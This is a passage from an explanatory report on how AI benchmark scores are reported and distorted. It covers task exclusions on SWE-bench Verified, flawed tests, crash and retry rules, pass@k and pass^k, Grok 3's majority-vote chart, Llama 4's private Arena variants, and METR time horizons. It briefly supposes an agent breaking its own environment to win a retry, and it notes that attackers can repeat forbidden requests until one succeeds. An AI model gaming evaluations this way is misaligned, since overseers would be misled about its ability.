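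This is good evidence for a model that solves about 60% of the tasks. It is weaker for a model near the top, since one that passed 97% of the 484 tasks but only those 11 of the other 16 would score 0.9 points lower on the full benchmark. It also concerns Epoch's exclusions, not OpenAI's. But even if GPT-5 were 20 points worse on its 23 missing tasks than on the others, its score would fall by only 0.9 points, to 74.0%. The worst case of 71.5% is therefore very pessimistic, though it needs no assumption about the missing tasks.

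Small differences can still change which model ranks first. Two days before the release of GPT-5, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) announced a score of 74.5% on all 500 tasks and noted that OpenAI's scores used 477. GPT-5 would have needed to pass about 16 of the 23 omitted tasks to stay ahead of Claude on all 500. Because OpenAI named the omitted tasks, anyone with Claude's task-by-task results could check which model did better on the same 477 by recomputing Claude's score.

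Even then, a lead of 0.4 points would mean little. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models with two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The bounds don't include this randomness, or the error from treating the 500 tasks as a sample of a wider set. Adding the usual sampling error for one attempt per task to each end would widen GPT-5's range from 71.5–76% to about 67.5–80%.

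The timing of an exclusion matters as much as its size. Suppose a model solves 375 of 500 tasks, or 75%. A laboratory that looked at the results and then found technical reasons to drop 23 of the failed tasks could report 375/477, or 78.6%. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this. It described the 477 tasks as a fixed subset validated on its own infrastructure, and Epoch AI noted that the company had already used 477 tasks for its earlier models o3 and o4-mini, so OpenAI didn't choose them to suit GPT-5.

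A report that leaves tasks out should therefore say how many, why, whether the evaluators chose them before seeing the results, and what the lowest and highest possible scores on the full set are. OpenAI could have written: "GPT-5 passed 74.9% of 477 tasks. We left out 23 others, as we did for earlier models, because their solutions did not reliably pass on our machines. The score on all 500 would be between 71.5% and 76%."

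### OpenAI's audit: 59.4% of what?

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: unfair tests, and models that had seen the answers in training. The evidence on tests comes from OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark), chosen because o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

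They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. For example, one issue describes a single bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others. The remaining 7 tasks had other problems.

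The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, which were the ones o3 did not solve consistently. Unfair tests cause failures, so they are more common among these tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. The news site The Decoder mistakenly applied the figure to the whole benchmark, reporting that "at least 59.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks are flawed". That would be 297 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 138 audited tasks were flawed, another 159 would have to come from the 362 that o3 solved consistently.

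The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the right denominator, converting the result to about 82 of all 500 tasks, or 16.4%. This is a minimum, because the audit did not check the other 362 tasks. If all of those were flawed too, the total would be 444 out of 500, or 88.8%. The true figure is probably much nearer the minimum, because a test that o3 passes consistently is clearly not impossible to pass, though it may still be too narrow if o3 happens to write its solution in the expected way.

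An earlier Epoch AI estimate was lower. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. Extending that rate to the other unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two entries had solved gave 10%. OpenAI's audit covered more tasks and used more reviewers per task, which may explain some of the difference, but both teams also had to judge how much a programmer can reasonably guess from an incomplete description.

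Later scores suggest that the 82 tasks are more solvable than OpenAI implied. In its audit, OpenAI judged their flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for the best model or human. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 418/500, or 83.6%. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had passed 97% of the 500 tasks, according to the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. It failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

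Some of this may be skill at guessing what a project's developers would expect, and some of the engineers' judgments may have been too harsh. The models may also have remembered some answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's later release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or exact details for some tasks. A flawed test can therefore give an advantage to a model that has seen the answer, and a score of 97% doesn't show how large that advantage was.

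Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents stronger tests for the benchmark and reports that they rejected 19.8% of the top 30 agents' previously passing solutions (2,184 of 11,041). The denominator here is passing solutions, so this percentage can't be added to OpenAI's share of flawed tasks.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. That is a share of the whole benchmark, and the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is at least 16.4%, not 59.4%. These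 figures don't show that SWE-Bench Pro has a smaller share of bad tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and kept 642, so the denominator has changed again.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls for a second score on any cleaner subset, but points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Evaluators therefore can't tell which 82 flawed tasks to drop in order to report scores on the remaining 418. Even with those verdicts, the cleaned benchmark would favour o3, because OpenAI searched for flaws only among tasks that o3 had trouble with. Dropping the flawed tasks would remove mostly o3's failures, while another model's failures on equally unfair tasks might stay in. A fair cleanup would audit all 500 tasks, or a random sample of them, by the same standard.

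### How memory and time limits become failures

A task that runs properly on one machine may crash on another. Coding agents usually work in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power, and the system shuts a container down when it uses too much memory. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a 2026 study, the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. The scaffold and tasks stayed the same, while the resources varied across six settings. Three of them show the pattern:

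| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the benchmark's recommended amount | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about +2 points, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but didn't clearly raise the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the additional memory was now helping the agent solve tasks. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many software packages, which works with plenty of memory but crashes under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which kind of model does better.

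The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. This rule is sensible for public leaderboards, but it doesn't replace a confidence interval, which measures a different source of error.

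Time limits have a similar effect. Anthropic noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when many people are using them, though it didn't measure this formally. An agent on a slow connection may run out of time on a task it could have solved. In an analysis of Terminal-Bench, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that the weakest agents failed more often by running out of time than by submitting wrong answers. The graders still tested whatever an agent had produced when its time ran out, and 11.8% of these attempts passed. Automatically failing every timeout would have counted them as failures.

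### Failure, exclusion or retry

Excluding 8 crashed attempts raised the invented laboratory's score from 60% to 62.5%. If the laboratory reran them instead, its score could be anywhere from 60% to 64%.

Excluding crashed attempts assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. Anthropic's results contradict this for memory crashes under tight limits. If 60% of an agent's attempts pass and 5.8% crash, excluding the crashes raises its score to 63.7%, even though most of the crashed attempts would have failed on a better machine too.

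Counting every crash as a failure has the opposite fault. *MANGO Arena* (2026) tested AI models that managed companies in a simulated supply chain, and its software at first recorded a failed call to a model as an order of zero goods and a violation of the rules. *MANGO Arena* traced the failures to two causes. One model had exceeded a limit on requests per minute, which was a problem with the test setup, and its failures disappeared once the testers slowed down. Another model, DeepSeek, had used its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens (the units of text that models produce) on hidden reasoning in its last seven failures and never given an answer. Those are real failures, because a user would experience them too.

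It makes sense to let the cause of a failed attempt determine whether it is repeated or counted, and to write that rule down before the test. If a fault, such as a network outage, would have affected any agent, the evaluator should repeat the attempt. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, allows a retry only after an infrastructure fault and keeps every retry in the record. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets stay in the denominator as failures. If a task remains unavailable, the evaluator should report the evaluation as incomplete rather than silently drop the task.

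The rule must also apply to attempts that passed. Suppose an agent passes 60% of the time, and a connection error that doesn't affect the result occurs in 10% of attempts. An evaluator who repeats only the failed attempts with such an error gives 4% of all attempts a second chance and raises the expected score to 62.4%. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) avoids this bias by treating every attempt with a connection error in the agent's vision service as inconclusive, whatever its outcome, and running it again. Its testers had earlier marked an agent as having failed when it correctly answered that the service was down.

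Crashes that the agent causes need stricter treatment, or an agent could get another try by breaking its own environment. Such damage is a real risk in *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that maintain computer networks and servers. *InfraBench* repeats an attempt only if the environment fails before the agent begins. Once the agent has begun, the attempt counts, and it scores zero if the agent leaves the environment too damaged for the grader to run.

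Memory crashes fall between these cases, since they depend on both the agent's choices and the machine. If the benchmark's rules set the memory limit, exceeding it counts as a failure. If the limit comes only from one laboratory's machines, the evaluator should raise it and repeat the attempt. Epoch AI does something similar with the token limit on SWE-bench Verified, setting it so high that models rarely reach it unless they are stuck in a loop.

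Some attempts will have no result even after a retry, and the evaluator can again give bounds for these. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) planned to count such attempts first as failures and then as successes, but all 1,080 of its attempts had a result. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports coverage, the share of planned attempts that received a score. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 attempts were scored, so the 11 missing attempts could change an overall pass rate by at most about half a percentage point. *Benchmarks as Software* filtered out roughly 27% of attempts as infrastructure errors in its analysis of failures on Terminal-Bench. If 27% of one agent's attempts were missing and it passed 60% of the rest, its pass rate over all attempts could be anywhere from 44% to 71%.

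## Best, average and worst of several tries: Llama 4 and τ-bench

Many published scores deliberately include extra chances. A company may let its model try each task several times and count the best attempt, or it may test several versions of a model and publish only the highest score. The best of several attempts is a good measure for someone who will also get several attempts, but the highest score among several versions overstates how good the top-scoring version is, because that version was probably lucky as well as good.

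### Four ways to combine attempts

When a model makes k attempts at each task, an evaluator can combine the results in at least four ways:

| Measure | What it estimates, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|
| Average, or pass@1 | The chance that a single attempt succeeds |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds |
| pass^k ("pass hat k") | The chance that all k attempts succeed |
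| Majority vote, or cons@k | The chance that the most common of k answers is correct |

As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level. The average doesn't depend on k, and a majority vote can do better or worse than a single attempt.

The obvious way to measure pass@8 is to make eight attempts at each task and count the tasks with a success, but one batch of eight gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the coding test HumanEval, made n = 200 attempts at each task, counted the successes c, and averaged this quantity over the tasks:

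pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed. The formula for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded.

Take a task on which the invented laboratory's model passed two of its four attempts. The four attempts form six pairs, and only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 5/6. A tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate p̂ = 1/2 into 1 − (1 − p̂)^k, which gives 3/4. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. On average it makes pass@k too low, and the similar shortcut p̂^k makes pass^k too high, so an agent looks more consistent than it is. With the correct formulas, the laboratory's 50 tasks give these results:

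| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 72% | 48% |
| 3 | 79% | 43% |
| 4 | 84% | 40% |

A reader can't work out the rest of the table from the 60% alone. Assuming that every task is equally hard would give a pass@4 of 97% and a pass^4 of 13%, but the tasks differ in difficulty.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models both average a 60% success rate. Model A succeeds 60% of the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on half of the tasks and 20% of the time on the others.

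| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 1 − 0.4⁸ = 99.9% | ½ + ½(1 − 0.8⁸) = 91.6% |
| pass^8 | 0.6⁸ = 1.7% | ½ + ½(0.2⁸) = 50.0% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71% | 52% |

The last row assumes that all the wrong answers to a question are the same and that a coin toss settles ties. Voting then lowers B's score, because the wrong answer usually wins on the harder half of the tasks. If the wrong answers were all different, voting would help B too, since a correct answer that appears only 20% of the time could still be the most common one.

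The right measure depends on what happens to the attempts afterwards. Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a programmer's complete set of tests or a mathematician's proof-checking program. Chen and colleagues found that their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the hidden tests were used to choose among them. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. A user without tests would therefore lose most of the gain. On a multiple-choice test with four options, pass@8 means almost nothing, because pure guessing scores 90%.

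The best setting for pass@k also changes with k. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A developer who reports pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore have used different settings for each, in which case a user could not get both scores with one configuration.

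The average is the right figure for a user who asks once and accepts the result. Models A and B are equally likely to help such a user with a randomly chosen task. An attacker trying to get a model to do something forbidden can usually ask again, so the relevant figure is the attacker's pass@k. If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Reporting only that the model refuses 95% of attempts is therefore misleading about how safe it is.

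### Why τ-bench counts only unbroken success

In customer service, by contrast, thousands of people may ask an airline's agent for the same kind of refund, and the airline wants all of them to get the correct outcome. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for this situation in *τ-bench*. They argued that pass@k suits work like programming, where extra attempts help a system discover a solution, and that pass^k suits work that demands reliability.

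In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer while following a company's policy and using tools to look up and change records. GPT-4 plays the customer from a written script. The 2024 version had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. An attempt succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. The best agent, based on GPT-4o, averaged 61.2% on the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%.

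Those results are for an old model, but they show how to read the two numbers together. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or 2%. It scored 25% because it succeeded on some tasks almost every time and on others rarely, which puts it between models A and B. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero and the customer's to one, so the customer phrased the same request differently in each attempt, and not all the failures came from randomness in the agent. Their pass^8 therefore measures how well an agent handles eight wordings of one request, which is closer to what a business needs than eight identical repetitions.

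Researchers still use pass^k. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, reports it on τ-bench. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, reports pass@1 and the ratio of pass^3 to pass@1. That ratio is the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a task would also succeed on the next two tries. It would be 36% for model A and 84% for model B. Reporting both numbers is a compact way to cover more than one value of k, because readers can multiply them to get pass^3.

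### Have agents become more reliable?

Repeated attempts at each task can also show whether newer models are more consistent, as well as more often right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 (an earlier version covered 14). Each model made five attempts at every task in two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing and the use of files, and the other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to the 26 in which earlier researchers had found no errors.

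For each task, the study takes the share of successful attempts p̂ and computes

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²,

then averages this over all tasks. A task that the agent passes in all five attempts, or in none, scores 1. Four passes or one pass give 0.36, and three passes or two give 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all the models, and that pass@k and pass^k moved far apart as a result. The finding is stronger than it looks, because five attempts flatter an inconsistent agent. One that succeeds on a coin toss has a true consistency of zero, but would average 0.2 on this measure, since some tasks would come out five to nothing or four to one by luck.

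The study's broader conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rising accuracy, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Reliability here is an average of several quantities, including consistency, how well an agent copes with reworded instructions and tool failures, and how well it judges its own chance of success.

Pass^k could have risen even if this conclusion is right. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on every task and one that succeeds 80% of the time have the same consistency, 0.36, but their pass^5 is 0.03% and 33%. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on capability, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. They report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Another likely reason is that weak models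 fail hard tasks every time. A company deciding whether to let an agent work alone should look at pass^k, while the consistency measure is more useful for diagnosing what kind of failures the agent has.

Someone who deploys model B can find the tasks on which it is weak and send those to a person, but model A's failures can turn up on any task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which comes from the same group, therefore asks evaluators to publish how much results on each task vary from run to run, along with the average. It also says that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but may be too little for an agent that acts without supervision.

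The evidence is limited because the study used only 26 airline tasks and one scaffold per benchmark. It also set the temperature to zero where it could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these figures suggest.

### Sixty-four votes for Grok 3

In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3 with a chart of scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives a score of 93.3% and labels it "cons@64", meaning that the model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer counted. The chart showed Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Tech Edition (2025) reported that OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score.

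Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the scores for single attempts, which put the models in the opposite order:

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in xAI's chart |

xAI denied that the chart was misleading, and its post did label the headline score correctly. Majority voting is also a legitimate way to run a model. It needs no checker, and it gives the user a single answer. The fault lay in the comparison, which set 64 attempts by one model against one attempt by another. Nobody could conclude from it that Grok 3 was better at mathematics. A fair chart would have compared the models at one attempt, at 64 votes, or both.

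Even with equal numbers of votes, models could use different amounts of computing. One attempt by a model that reasons at length may use more than several by a model that answers quickly. According to a news report reposted by the blog Kowatek, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody knew how much computing each model had needed for its best score. Voting also works only where answers are short enough to match exactly. A program can count the numerical answers from 64 attempts at a competition problem, but 64 essays or pieces of software would all be different.

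xAI's announcement also mentioned a success of another kind: an early version of Grok 3, under the codename "chocolate", had come first on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Developers often test unreleased models there under false names, and some of them test a great many.

### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the one they prefer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a 20-point lead means voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead means about 64%.

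In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models being tested privately, they also collected 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and recorded anonymous models' replies to questions about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate image leaderboard was included. Arena let developers see the private scores and didn't require them to publish any. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

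One of the new models, Llama 4 Maverick, rose to second place in April 2025. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the ranking puzzled users, possibly because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one they could use. If so, the score was an estimate for the wrong model, regardless of its statistical error.

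Choosing the variant with the highest score tends to make the reported score too high, even when that variant is the one released. Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would produce. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score will be about 20 points too high.

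| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | +6 points |
| 5 | +12 points |
| 10 | +15 points |
| 27 | +20 points |
| 50 | +22 points |

The first few variants cause most of the error. The error is proportional to the noise, so more votes would reduce it. Twenty points can easily change a ranking. For example, if a developer's 27 variants all have a true score of 1,190 and a rival enters one model with a true score of 1,200, the developer's best variant will score higher than the rival's model about 80% of the time.

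Real variants differ in quality, and this was the central issue in the dispute that followed. If their true scores vary with standard deviation t and the random error has standard deviation s, the winner of 27 will score about 2.0 × √(t² + s²) points above the average variant. A share t² / (t² + s²) of that lead is real. With t and s both equal to 10 points, the winner leads by 28 points, of which 14 reflect a better model and 14 are luck. Greater variation in quality increases both the winner's lead and the share of it that users will get.

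Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures. A summary box says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, while the main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena's operators replied that the 100 points came from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, unrelated to the site's data. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is plausible for the part due to luck. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so by the calculation above the best of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high on average. The simulated gains of 50 or 100 points must include large real differences between variants, so they shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much a score overstates a model's ability.

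The Arena operators see the real part as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable, but a developer allowed 27 entries is still compared with developers who made one. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew private testing was possible. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit variants, capacity permitting.

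Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the site, entering the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. It must be noise, because the models were identical, but a developer who published only the higher score would gain four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059. Based on the published intervals, the 95% interval for that 38-point difference is about 4 to 72, so at least some of it is probably real.

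The scores of Meta's 27 variants are private, so readers can't tell how much Meta gained. They can say only that if Meta used those tests to choose what to enter, the selection pushed the score upwards.

### How to report a winner

The simplest remedy is to state how many versions the developer tried. A reader who knows this number and the standard error can estimate the error from the table above. The same applies to prompts, scaffolds and random seeds. If the invented laboratory had tried ten equally good prompts on its 50 tasks and reported the best, its 60% would have become about 64%. (The relevant standard error here is only 2.4 points, since all ten prompts face the same tasks and only prediction noise matters.)

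A better remedy is to test the winner again on fresh data and report only the new result, because the luck that made it the winner won't carry over. On a benchmark with fixed tasks, a developer can use half the tasks to choose a version and report its score on the other half. On Arena, new votes can serve as the fresh data. Discarding the old votes removes the error at once, while mixing old and new votes reduces it only gradually. If a variant wins with 1,000 votes and a score that is 20 points too high, adding another 2,000 votes will leave it about 7 points too high.

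Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, adopts part of this. Developers may still test several variants privately, but Arena marks a score from those tests as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. If users can try a model on Arena before its official release, the developer must confirm that the tested and released versions are identical. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants or their scores.

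Fresh votes can't remove every advantage of private testing, because developers also receive the conversations and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the size of the effect on the real leaderboard is unknown. But if there is such an effect, new votes from the same kind of visitors will reproduce it, and the score will be accurate for Arena's visitors but too high for everyone else.

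Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing all the scores would be the most informative remedy, because readers could see whether the winner scored well above the other variants or only slightly above them. A developer could do this before the rules change by writing, for example, "We tested 27 variants in private. Their scores ranged from 1,180 to 1,221, with a median of 1,200. We released the highest-scoring one, which scored 1,203 in 3,000 new votes."

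## A fitted midpoint and disputed runs: METR's time horizons

A pass rate means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the tasks were, and it stops distinguishing the best models once they pass nearly every task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tries to avoid both problems by expressing a model's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is how long humans typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, the model's 50% time horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes.

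METR's chart of these horizons against release dates is one of the best known in AI, and people often compare it with Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, unlike the quantity in Moore's law, a time horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a direct physical measurement. It depends on the tasks METR chose, the people it timed and the curve it fitted to the results.

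### From human times to a horizon

The January 2026 version of METR's test has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest task takes a human about a second, and the longest tasks take more than 20 hours. A program checks every solution.

To find out how long each task takes, METR hires skilled professionals and times them. It then takes the *geometric mean* of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If two engineers need 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the arithmetic mean is 5 hours. People's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, and the geometric mean keeps one very slow engineer from dominating the result. But a manager paying for all the hours would want the arithmetic mean, which METR estimates would make the human times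 about 25% longer. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

The model then makes six to eight attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is a task's human time, the model's predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The chance of success is one half when t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This equation is close to the one NIST used for GPQA Diamond, in which the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. It uses the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty.

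For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones.

The curve also gives the task length for any other success rate:

length at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

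With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, values close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve looks like this:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. With a steeper slope of β = 1, the 50% horizon could still be 12 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. A report that gives only the 50% figure therefore leaves out how reliable the model is on shorter tasks. The same two parameters determine both figures, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. METR warns that better performance on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve.

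METR computes the 95% interval with a three-level bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each sample. Because METR resamples tasks as well as attempts, its interval corresponds to the wider of the two GPQA Diamond intervals, the one for generalized accuracy.

### What a time horizon is not

A horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also can't be added together to make a long one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times.

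People also can't safely hand a model every task shorter than its horizon, because at the horizon half its attempts fail. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and the curve above reaches that rate at about one minute. The one-minute figure is itself unreliable, because a test of this size can't measure such high success rates precisely. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if errors in the tests made 2% impossible, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

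The "50%" is an average over tasks as well as attempts. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. In the example of two models with the same average, it was closer to model B than to model A, which had the same chance on every task. Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern throughout METR's data. 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent given the fitted curve. A company that can find out which two-hour tasks a model always passes may be able to rely on it for those, even though its average at that length is 50%.

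Finally, a horizon applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic checks, and the people it timed had no previous knowledge of the projects. An experienced employee who knew the code would often be faster. With the same method, horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a model with a five-hour horizon on software might have one of only three to eight minutes on screen-based tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, treats the resulting horizons as benchmark-specific summaries that depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks. It treats the curve as a convenient shape rather than an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

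### Why the intervals grew

As models improved, METR's intervals became much wider:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 48 min to 2 h 45 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h |

The upper end is 1.8 times the estimate for o3, 4.2 times for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times for Opus 4.6.

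To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, an evaluator needs shorter tasks that the model mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. METR's test has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has plenty of tasks beyond o3's horizon but few beyond Opus 4.6's. Some bootstrap samples leave out most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, and the curve fitted to those samples can cross 50% at a much greater length. The lower end of the interval is less uncertain because the test has more tasks of a few hours.

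The shallow curve makes the problem worse. With β = 0.6, if the true success rate on 12-hour tasks is 60% instead of 50%, the horizon is almost 24 hours instead of 12. The test has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Even if the model's results on each of them were perfectly consistent, a pass rate near 50% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. This is only a rough guide because the fit also draws on shorter tasks, but it shows why errors of a factor of two are common.

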